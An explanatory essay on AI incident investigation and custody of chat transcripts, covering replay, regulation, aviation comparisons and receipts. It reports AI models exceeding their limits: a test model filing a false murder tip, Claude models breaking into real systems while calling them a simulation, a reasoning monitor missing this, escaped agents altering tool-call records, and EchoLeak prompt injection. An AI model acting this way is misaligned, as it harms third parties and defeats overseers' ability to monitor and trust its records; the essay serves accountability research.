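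People whom a user has harmed would lose the most if only the user held the key to the transcripts. If Stein-Erik Soelberg had held the only key to his chats, his mother's estate could not have read anything OpenAI handed over. A judge in a civil case can order a living user to unlock a record, but in criminal cases, American courts disagree about whether forcing suspects to reveal a password violates their right not to incriminate themselves.

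### Lost keys and dead users

People lose phones and forget passwords far more often than they sue an AI company. A company that holds the encryption key can restore a user's history after a password reset, but if only the user holds the key, losing it makes the transcripts permanently unreadable. Apple lets users hold the only keys to most of their iCloud data, but first requires them to choose a trusted contact or save a recovery code. A chatbot company could require the same, although a thief or a controlling partner could find a code kept on paper.

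When a user dies, their transcripts can become unreadable, just as they can when a key is lost, because nobody else may know where a spare key is. Adam Raine's father found his son's conversations on the boy's phone. If the only key had been on a phone that nobody could unlock, the family might have had no evidence to begin a lawsuit with, and OpenAI could not have supplied any. The law on digital inheritance wouldn't help, because an executor with a court order would receive only encrypted text. That is the right outcome for some users. Others could leave the recovery code with their will, or rely on a split key that a trustee and the company could use after seeing a death certificate.

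A key split among several people still works after one part is lost only if it was set up to work without every part. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members include many of the world's encryption experts, held an online election for its leadership. Three trustees each held part of the key, and all three parts were needed to count the votes. One trustee lost theirs, so the votes couldn't be counted. The association reran the election with a rule that any two of the three trustees could open the result.

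## What do investigators need after an AI system causes harm?

After an AI system causes harm, some investigators want to know why it failed so they can prevent a repeat. Others want to decide who should pay or face punishment. These aims require different evidence. The tribunal in Moffatt held Air Canada responsible without learning why its chatbot had given the wrong answer. A screenshot of the conversation was enough to assign blame but would have been little help to an engineer trying to fix the chatbot.

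### One wrong answer, four possible causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods that aviation and other industries use to trace accidents. It sorts the causes of an agent's failure into three groups, and one incident can have causes from all three. System factors come from how a company built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors come from the task, tools and information in a particular use. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did, though the term doesn't imply that an agent thinks like a person.

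The transcript of the storm claim can't show which of at least four faults led the agent to promise 60 days.

| Possible cause | What would reveal it | How to prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Bad instruction: an employee typed 60 into the system prompt | The system prompt as it stood that day | Correct the prompt |
| Model error: the search returned 30, but the model wrote 60 | The search result that the model received | Have other software check deadlines before the customer sees them |
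| Poisoned document: someone planted a false deadline in a file the agent searches | The file's text and editing history | Remove the file and limit who can add others |
| Faulty tool: the search returned a different customer's policy | The search request, the raw response and the tool's error log | Repair the search |

The insurer's liability to the customer might be the same in all four cases, but if its engineers fixed the wrong fault, the agent could give the next customer the same wrong deadline.

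Ezell and colleagues separate what a company should put in an incident report from what it should keep in case investigators ask. The report should identify the model, its version and its tools, and include logs with sensitive details removed. The company should keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component, the model's reasoning, a log of changes to each version, and the state of each tool (such as the contents of a shopping cart) before, during and after the incident. They suggest keeping complete logs for a limited period by default, and for longer when an agent does risky work, such as helping people make financial decisions. They accept that a full investigation may be impossible when a customer has zero data retention.

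EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how little outsiders can establish without these records. An e-mail containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Microsoft's software had failed to filter the e-mail, but not whether the model had mistaken the attacker's command for the user's or had identified it as malicious and complied anyway.

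### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was testing the model by having it invent tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page described a killing and had a form for witnesses. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page.

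Nobody was chatting with the model, so there was no ordinary transcript. The table shows what investigators can learn from the rest of the record. The details of the instructions and the page come from Anthropic's report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

| Part of the record | What it shows, or could show |
|---|---|
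| Instructions | They banned logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases and "anything destructive", but not submitting forms |
| Web page | It contained no description of the killer, so the model invented the match |
| Model's reasoning | Whether the model treated the form as an exercise or as a real police service |
| Tool call and response | The exact text and time of the tip, and whether the website confirmed receiving it |
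| Police records | The tip arrived, but the police system flagged it as spam and nobody investigated it |
| Anthropic's monitoring records | Why nobody at the company noticed the tip |

The gap in the instructions doesn't explain why the model posed as a witness. That was a model error, and just adding "do not submit forms" to the instructions would not correct it. Anthropic also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. An investigator with only the police's copy would probably have looked for a human hoaxer.

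Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until the company found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for the delay. If a business customer's agent, running through the API, had sent the same tip, Anthropic would normally have deleted its copy of the transcript after 30 days. Test logs generally contain much less about private individuals than customers' chats do, so AI companies can keep them for years with little risk to privacy.

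These records would not settle who was to blame. Laws against false reports usually punish people who know the information is false, and nobody at Anthropic knew the model had sent a tip.

### Why a replay may not repeat the failure

An engineer can often test a broken machine by running it again, but a language model normally generates each word partly at random, so a replay may not reproduce an error. Suppose the storm agent gives the wrong deadline in one run out of 50. The chance that ten replays all give the right deadline is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Investigators would need 149 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

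Switching off a model's random choice of words doesn't guarantee the same answer each time. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times with the random choice switched off and still got 80 different answers. The answers varied because servers process requests in batches of varying size, which slightly changes the arithmetic.

The model may also no longer be available. Adam Raine used GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026. A company that keeps a retired model's files can still run it for investigators, but outsiders can't run it without the company's help.

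Hidden instructions can change even faster. Ezell and colleagues cite a May 2025 incident in which a change to the system prompt of xAI's Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Someone who repeated a user's question after xAI reversed the change would probably have received an ordinary answer. Web pages, stored memories and search results also change.

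A useful replay therefore depends on the company having saved, at the time, the exact model version, its settings, all the text it received and every tool's response. Investigators can then give the model the saved search result instead of searching the insurer's files again. They can change one input at a time to see which one matters. If correcting the system prompt makes the 60-day answer disappear across hundreds of runs, the prompt was probably the cause.

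### When the full record misleads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The company had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. In their written reasoning, the models repeatedly called the real internet a simulation, and the company took this as evidence of what they believed. It later concluded that the models had interpreted strong evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it should not have relied only on what they said they believed. Its July diagnosis was wrong even though the full record was available, including the reasoning that developers can't normally read.

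Anthropic revised its view partly by restarting the models from chosen points in the record and editing the evidence they saw. One research model had stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped in the original incident by luck. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, behaved much the same when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

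Only someone with access to the model can do these experiments. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies give investigators secure access, on company premises or through a special connection, for incidents serious enough to justify it. Even with full access, Anthropic could not find a single root cause in Mythos 5's training.

A model's reasoning can also mislead automated investigators. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Investigators should therefore check a model's explanation against its actions and the tools' responses.

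### Records split among agents and companies

An outside partner had built all four security exercises, so Anthropic may not have held all the evidence. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office asks whether anyone at Anthropic or the security firm Irregular had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, whether anyone collected network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them. Casar had asked the first question in August and complained that Anthropic's reply didn't address it. If someone had collected network logs, they could show that the models had reached the internet, regardless of what the models wrote in their reasoning.

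Responsibility is similarly spread across ordinary agents. Suppose the storm agent passes the customer's question to a claims contractor's agent, which uses another company's policy search. The insurer has the customer's words, the contractor has its agent's instructions, and the search company knows which document it returned. If the storm agent summarised the question before passing it on, the mistake may be in the summary, which the customer never saw.

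Investigators also have to match the three logs. If the companies' clocks differ by a few seconds and the search tool handles hundreds of requests a minute, timestamps won't show which search belonged to the storm chat. The first agent can solve this by creating a reference number that every later agent and tool copies into its log. Bengio and colleagues include traceable identity among their ten principles for managing agents.

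The companies also need to agree on how long to keep their records. If the insurer keeps its log for two years, the contractor for 90 days and the search company for 30, investigators can reconstruct the whole chain only during the first 30 days.

People can also be part of the chain. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) include human approvals and overrides in their proposed minimum record. They haven't tested the framework, but the recommendation is sensible. If an employee approved the 60-day answer, the insurer may need to change its approval process as well as its agent.

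### What regulators can demand

Current reporting laws cover only the most serious incidents and mostly require companies to describe what happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the main rules.

| Rule or power | What it covers | Does it reach transcripts? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | Not automatically; authorities can ask for logs, which may not contain the messages |
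| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident involving the most advanced models | No; the company sends a short description |
| White House statement of 9 October 2026 | Incidents involving any AI company's models | It doesn't mention them |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demands | Possible unfair or deceptive practices | They could, but the reported demands don't mention them |

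Under Article 73, a serious incident includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law. The provider has two days to report an infrastructure disruption, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other incidents. The European Commission's draft form has fields for the product's identity and software version, what went wrong and the likely cause. Until the provider has informed the authorities, Article 73 also bars it from altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This restriction helps investigators replay the incident, but it doesn't require the provider to save the conversation.

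ChatGPT is not normally a high-risk system, so Article 73 would not usually cover a death like Adam Raine's. The AI Act separately requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models. Under a draft of the EU's code of practice for those companies, which Ezell and colleagues quote, these reports would describe the outputs that led to the incident. That is closer to a transcript, but the company would still choose what to include.

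Under SB 53, companies must report harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model or by unauthorised access to its files. They must also report some cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. A company has 15 days to report to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short, plain description. The Philadelphia tip would not qualify, because it injured nobody and the model wasn't deceiving Anthropic. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of an incident.

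The White House set a broader requirement after Anthropic disclosed several incidents involving government systems. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that a test model had also submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website. The administration's Super Intelligence Force said AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and called this "not optional". Its statement doesn't define an incident or set a penalty for hiding one.

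The FTC has more power to obtain documents. In October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The demands cover documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and details of privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

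Documents on a security incident could easily include a test log. The FTC would have a harder time getting users' chats. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, the agency might need a warrant or the user's consent, not just a civil demand.

The FTC enforces consumer protection law, and its demands for information help it prepare for possible lawsuits. Its investigators can show that a company misled people about safety even if they never find out why a model failed. Engineers who expect their notes to become evidence may write less frankly about their mistakes, which would make the cause of a failure harder to find.

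### What outside evaluators may see

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is investigating the four security incidents under an agreement with Anthropic. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR. The agreement runs for eight weeks, unless the two sides extend it. METR's involvement helped before its investigation began, because Anthropic found the transcripts that revealed the fourth incident while preparing material for METR.

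In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. The company can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. The next month OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose embedded assessors work within an agreed scope. Such access doesn't necessarily include customers' conversations, since AI companies restrict which of their own employees can read them. The evaluators depend on the companies' consent, whereas the FTC can ask a court to enforce its demands.

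### The comparison with aviation

After a serious airline accident in the United States, the cockpit voice recorder goes to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency. The law bars the NTSB from releasing the audio, but requires it to publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident. People suing the airline can normally get the recording only if a judge reviews it privately and decides they need it for a fair trial.

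Annex 13, the international standard on aviation accident investigations from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, states that the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Countries may release cockpit recordings for purposes other than the investigation only if a designated authority decides that the benefits outweigh the likely harm to that investigation and future ones. They must keep the audio itself from the public. These rules aim to let pilots speak freely at work and cooperate with investigators after an accident.

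Aviation also shows why someone must act quickly after an accident to stop records from being deleted. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time after the landing, so it recorded over the accident. Congress passed a law that year to extend recordings to 25 hours.

The comparison with airline crashes works best for an AI incident that people notice at once, such as an agent shutting down a hospital's computers. An independent investigator could then secure the full record, as the NTSB secures a flight recorder. Unlike airline crashes, which are rare and public, harmful chats are often private and go unnoticed, even by the user. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) describes too many incidents for any agency to investigate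 each one as the NTSB investigates a crash.

Finding the incidents is a large task. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four break-ins. It then scanned about 481 million, used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by that scan, and found no others as serious. A regulator that did the same with users' chats would have to search millions of private conversations that had harmed nobody. Automated searches would also miss some harm. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

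Copying the limits on using cockpit recordings in court would also be risky. A plane crash leaves wreckage, flight data and often witnesses, but the transcript may be the only direct evidence of what an AI system told someone. If the law kept litigants from getting it, families like the Raines could be worse off than they are now. Legislators could protect the investigators' interviews and working notes while leaving the company's original record open to discovery.

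NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation near misses is a better model for chatbots. Pilots and others submit reports, NASA removes names before sharing them, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for reporting AI near misses. If chatbots had one like NASA's, a user could attach the conversation that went wrong, and investigators would get the transcript without searching anyone else's.

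## Who should hold the record?

A reporting system like NASA's works only if somebody has kept the conversation. The AI company or the deployer usually holds the record now. The user could hold it instead or share custody with the company, and an independent trustee or a public body could also hold a copy. The same six questions apply to each arrangement: whether the user can prove a claim, whether the holder can alter or lose the record, who reads it day to day, whether investigators can get it, how large a target it is for thieves, and how much the arrangement costs.

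### The company alone

Companies hold most transcripts today because their software creates them. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recommends that banks, hospitals and insurers that use AI record who acted on a model's output, who could have overruled it and what happened next. It argues that a company with such a record can adopt AI quickly because it can defend every decision. The company also has the layers that users never see. In the storm claim, an honest insurer could find the sixth message and the policy search behind it in minutes and pay it.

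The main objection to the company holding the record is that customers have to get their evidence from the party they are making a claim against. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) lists this as a weakness in the remedies for harm by AI agents. An honest company can also hold a false record if the agent tampers with it. The paper cites an investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents that had escaped containment attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The agents had altered what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts that investigators reviewed.

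A company may also have no record. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that some logging on Google's cloud service for AI models is off until the deployer enables it, as on AWS.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes that when an agent sends a request to another organisation, that organisation should log which agent and model acted, when, and with which tool, but store only a hash of the details. An auditor could then check the log without reading private prompts. If the storm agent used a contractor's policy search, the contractor would have a second record of the request, but the customer would still have no record.

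### The user alone

Zhang proposes a "Right to History", which would entitle people to a complete, verifiable record of what an AI agent does on their own hardware. Existing rules are mostly written for a company that runs a central log, but someone who runs an agent at home is its provider, deployer and overseer at once. Zhang's PunkGo software keeps the record on that person's computer. Similarly, Meta's Incognito Chat lets only the user keep a copy of conversations with a hosted chatbot.

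Keeping the record on the user's own device protects privacy best. No company employee can browse the chats, and a thief has to break into each device separately. But the user is also a party to any dispute, and can lose the record or, even with PunkGo, rewrite it.

In the storm claim, the customer could produce a saved chat in which the agent promised 60 days, and the insurer could call it a forgery but would have no log to compare it with. If the agent had given the correct limit, the customer could delete the chat. Nobody could trace the cause of a wrong answer, because the insurer would have no record of the policy search.

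### Both, with matching receipts

Under shared custody, the company keeps the full record, and the user keeps the transcript with signed receipts that match it. Xing and colleagues' prototype works roughly this way for chatbots. Hua and colleagues have built a version for agents' actions that also makes the provider pay when its record is missing:

1. The agent's provider registers a promise, such as "the agent will e-mail only these addresses", and puts a deposit into an escrow program on a blockchain.
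2. After each recorded action or permission, the provider's software signs a hash of the record so far and sends it to the user. The record itself stays with the provider.
3. A user who believes the agent broke the promise files a challenge and posts a bond.
4. The provider has three days to send the record to an independent verifier, who checks it against the user's latest signed hash and then against the promise.
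5. If the agent broke the promise, or the record is missing or doesn't match, the user receives the payout and gets the bond back. Otherwise the provider keeps the bond.

The fifth step is the best argument for this arrangement because the provider loses if it can't produce the log, whatever the reason. US federal courts, by contrast, reserve their harshest sanctions for logs lost on purpose. The system added less than 80 milliseconds to each tool call and cost less than one cent per session, not counting the money tied up in the deposit.

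The automatic payout would be less useful in the storm claim, because the system records tool calls and permissions, and the agent made its 60-day promise in an ordinary sentence. In tests on simulated airline and retail customer service, Hua and colleagues detected a violation in only 16% to 19% of the runs that contained one. The rate rose to 58% to 63% after they gave the agents a structured way to ask for permission. The system also relies on the provider to install the recording software properly. A receipt covering the words on the screen would matter more to the customer than the escrow. The customer could produce the signed sixth message, and the insurer's log would show where the figure of 60 came from.

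Receipts don't shrink the company's own store of readable chats, and companies still have little reason to issue them. Figuera suggests three incentives: a legal requirement, payment systems that settle only transactions with receipts, and customers who pay more for services that provide them. Only a legal requirement seems likely to help the storm customer, who probably chose the insurer long before needing to chat with its agent.

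### An independent trustee

A trustee would hold an encrypted copy of the transcript that it could not open alone, for example because the key is split. No trustee appears to offer this for ordinary chatbot conversations. The closest design is Figuera's Sello, which publishes encrypted receipts. The receipts contain hashes of what the agent sent and received, not the text, so a trustee would need to store the text too. Sello also has no spare key, so an owner who loses theirs can't read any past receipts.

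Finance offers a partial precedent. For years, a US broker that stored records electronically had to name an outside party who would give regulators access if the broker did not. Since a 2022 amendment, brokers can name a senior executive instead. HaystackID sells a service that preserves AI conversations as evidence, but a firm that works for an insurer is not a neutral trustee for the insurer's customers.

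A trustee's copy would survive if the customer lost their phone, the insurer went bankrupt or a manager wanted to delete the chat. In the storm claim, the customer and the trustee could open the copy together without the insurer's consent. However, a trustee can preserve only what it receives. If the insurer supplied the copy, it could send an altered version that promised 30 days, so the customer's browser should confirm the text before the trustee seals it. Somebody also has to pay the trustee, and customers may doubt its independence if the insurer does.

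### A public body

Since 2018 the Beijing Internet Court has run a blockchain on which companies deposit hashes of electronic evidence, so that judges can later check files against them. The court's system doesn't need the text of every file. Figuera sketches, but hasn't built, a more intrusive option in which a service would encrypt each receipt for both the agent's owner and a regulator, so that the regulator could read it during an audit without the owner's help.

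Public custody is the best arrangement for finding and correcting a problem that affects many customers. If the insurer's agent had promised 300 customers a 60-day deadline, each customer would know only about their own chat, but an insurance regulator holding the transcripts could find all 300 chats and order the insurer to honour the deadline.

The objection to a public body holding the record is that the state would have an archive of private conversations. The warrant requirement in the People-First bills would mean little if a government agency already had the chats. A public body that receives a record only after a complaint or a serious incident would avoid most of this danger, though somebody else would have to keep the record until then.

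### The comparison

| Test | Company alone | User alone | Both, with receipts | Trustee with sealed copy | Public body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the user prove a claim? | Only if the company cooperates or a court makes it | Perhaps, but the company can dispute the copy | Yes, for the messages on the screen | Yes, if the user's device confirmed the copy | Yes, if the body grants access |
| Can the holder alter or lose the record? | Both | Both | Either side can lose its copy, but the other can detect changes | It can lose the copy, but the user can detect changes | Both, though it has less motive |
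| Who reads it day to day? | Company staff and reviewers | The user | The user, company staff and reviewers | Nobody reads the sealed copy | Officials, unless it is encrypted |
| Can investigators reach it? | Yes, with legal authority | Only through the user, and without most hidden layers | Yes, including the hidden layers | Yes, if a second key holder agrees | Yes, immediately |
| How large a target is it? | Large | Small | Large, plus the user's copy | Large, but encrypted | The largest |
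| What does it cost? | Little beyond present storage | Little, but the user bears the risk of loss | Under one cent per session in Hua and colleagues' test, plus deposits | Fees, storage and key management | Storage and staff on a national scale |

Receipts and a trustee are the hardest options to choose between. Receipts are cheaper, and the storm customer who keeps them has everything needed to prove the promise. A trustee is better when the user has lost the receipts or died. A trustee's fees could be out of proportion to a claim the size of Moffatt's, but they are easier to justify for an agent that advises on medicines or manages someone's savings.

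The choice between user-only custody and receipts is also close. User-only custody is far better for privacy and receipts are far better for evidence, so the right choice depends on how likely a dispute is and how much the conversation reveals. Having a trustee hold a sealed copy doesn't help privacy much if the company keeps a readable one for its own use, so a trustee doesn't necessarily combine the advantages of both.

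### When the user has died and the chat names someone else

Suppose a woman dies of an infection after asking a chatbot about her symptoms for two weeks. Her husband, who is her executor, suspects the chatbot told her to wait before seeing a doctor. In the same conversation, she wrote about her brother's heroin addiction, which her husband doesn't know about. The brother wants the chat kept private.

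If only the company has the record, it decides what to withhold unless a court intervenes. It might use the brother's privacy as a reason to hide its chatbot's bad advice. If only the woman has the record, her husband can't learn what the chatbot told her without her passcode, which would also let him read everything else, including the messages about her brother.

Receipts would let the husband prove what the chatbot wrote, but would also prove that the messages about the brother were genuine. A trustee could do better, because the trustee and the company could open the chat and an independent reviewer could release the messages about her symptoms while withholding the others. If each message has its own hash, the husband can check that the released messages are unaltered and see how many were withheld. A public investigator, such as a coroner, could read the whole conversation and report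 on the medical advice without mentioning the brother, although a permanent public archive might expose him to later requests for the record.

Existing law gives the brother uneven protection. Under the GDPR, he can ask the company to give him the data it holds about him or to erase it, though the husband's legal claim could justify keeping it. California's right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the person asking, so he couldn't use it to delete what his sister typed. The model bill by Winters and colleagues gives users access to their own chat logs, but that right doesn't help someone named in another user's logs.

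The brother may not know that he appears in the chat. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that requiring an account with the provider can exclude affected people from challenging a record. It recommends that public documentation state who may bring a challenge, what evidence they need, which organisation reviews the challenge and what alternatives there are for people who can't see the record.

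The brother should not be able to veto the release of the conversation. If the woman wrote that he had told her to ignore the fever, that message could help explain her death. A judge or independent reviewer should read the conversation first and release what is relevant to the death. Removing names won't always protect the brother, because her husband would know whom she meant by "my brother".

### Crash-recorder data as a precedent

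American law already separates ownership from custody for one kind of recording. Most cars have an event data recorder, which stores details such as speed and braking around the time of a crash. Before 2015 there were no federal standards for who owned these data, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Driver Privacy Act of 2015* (2015). The Act, which became law as part of U.S. Congress' *FAST Act* (2015), makes the data the property of the car's owner or, if the car is leased, the lessee. Anyone else may access them only if:

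- a court or an administrative authority authorises it
- an owner or lessee consents
- federal safety investigators need the data and don't disclose the owner's identity
- emergency medical staff need the data to respond to a crash
- researchers study traffic safety without disclosing the owner's identity

The main idea carries over well to chats. After a crash, a repair shop or insurer may have the car, but that doesn't entitle it to read the recorder. Similarly, a law could let an insurer store a chat while limiting what the insurer may do with it. The closed list of exceptions is also useful, especially the rule that investigators and researchers can use the data without revealing whose data it is.

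A car's event data recorder and a chatbot history hold very different content. Under the older rules, a recorder that met federal standards captured the five seconds before a crash, with two readings per second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a rule from the US road safety agency, phases in a requirement for 20 seconds and ten readings per second between 2028 and 2031. The data are stored only after a crash or similar event, and PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Delays Event Data Recorder Mandate Until 2031* notes that they need not identify anyone. A chatbot history can cover years and describe the user's family, and a conversation has no equivalent of a crash to trigger storage.

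The Act's consent exception would also be too loose for chatbots. A car owner can consent by agreeing to a subscription that describes how the company will retrieve and use the data. A chatbot company could put the same clause in its terms, and most users would accept without reading it. EPIC's *Senate Committee Approves Modest Driver Privacy Bill* (2015) notes that the same committee had approved a stronger bill the year before.

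A car's owner can also change. Hirst Applegate, a law firm, points out that the Act requires permission from "an owner", who need not be the person who owned the car at the time of the accident. So an insurer that takes ownership of a wrecked car might be able to consent to having its recorder read. The right to a transcript should stay with the person who had the conversation, even if a company later buys the service or takes over the account.

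Ownership also doesn't protect the data from tampering. A group from the engineering association IEEE told NHTSA that strangers could use a car's diagnostic port to copy or delete crash data. It proposed encrypted keys for the owner and for people with a legal exception. A transcript law would need a similar technical safeguard, because a customer who owns a chat still can't prove what was said if the insurer has changed the only copy.

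### Companions, insurers and employers

The Driver Privacy Act also shows why the same ownership rule would not suit every AI service. Workplace Privacy Report advises companies that monitor their vehicles to review the Act, under which an employee who drives a company car has no ownership right in its crash data. If the law similarly gave transcripts to whoever held the account, employers would own their workers' chats, and the insurer would own the storm conversation because it pays the AI company.

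The People-First campaign's model bill covers chatbots in general, but its federal counterpart, U.S. Congress' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), excludes software that gives only contextual replies and can't respond outside a narrow purpose. This exclusion may cover the insurer's agent. For customer service, the Act instead requires a business to disclose that it uses a chatbot and to transfer the customer to a person in the United States on request. That person might have corrected the 60-day figure, but a customer who never asked for a transfer would have no right under the bill to the chat log.

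Shared custody is the best fit for an insurer's agent. The insurer already has a claim file and decides whether to pay, so it should keep the full record for as long as the customer can sue, and it should give the customer a signed copy. Keeping the record adds little to what the insurer's staff already know about the customer.

Conversations with companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, need stronger privacy. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) recommends retention limits for sensitive topics, rights to move and erase data, and independent audits, including surprise inspections of how companies use their logs. It predicts that these safeguards would reduce harm and increase trust. Most of these conversations would suit a history that only the user can unlock, with an optional recovery key for someone the user chooses. But people harmed by a user,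 as Suzanne Adams was, might then never obtain the evidence. An adult or a trustee, not necessarily a parent, may need to hold a child's recovery key.

At work, a key that only the employee holds gives less protection than it seems to, because an employer can demand that the employee unlock the chat, and the employee may fear losing their job if they refuse. The employer also needs a record of what its agents do. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a security standard that calls for logs of who approved an agent's important actions, when, and with what details and outcome. The employer should keep that log, but give employees a signed copy of any conversation it uses to discipline or assess them. Private questions to a workplace chatbot should be kept in a separate area that managers can't search without a specific reason.

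All three services could still follow one minimum rule, that anyone who talks to an AI system should be able to save a copy of the conversation whose authenticity the company can't later deny. Beyond that, the stakes and the balance of power are better guides to who should hold the record than the product's name, because people use the same chatbot for both work and comfort. An outside copy matters most when one organisation runs the agent, keeps the only log and decides the dispute, as the insurer does in the storm claim.
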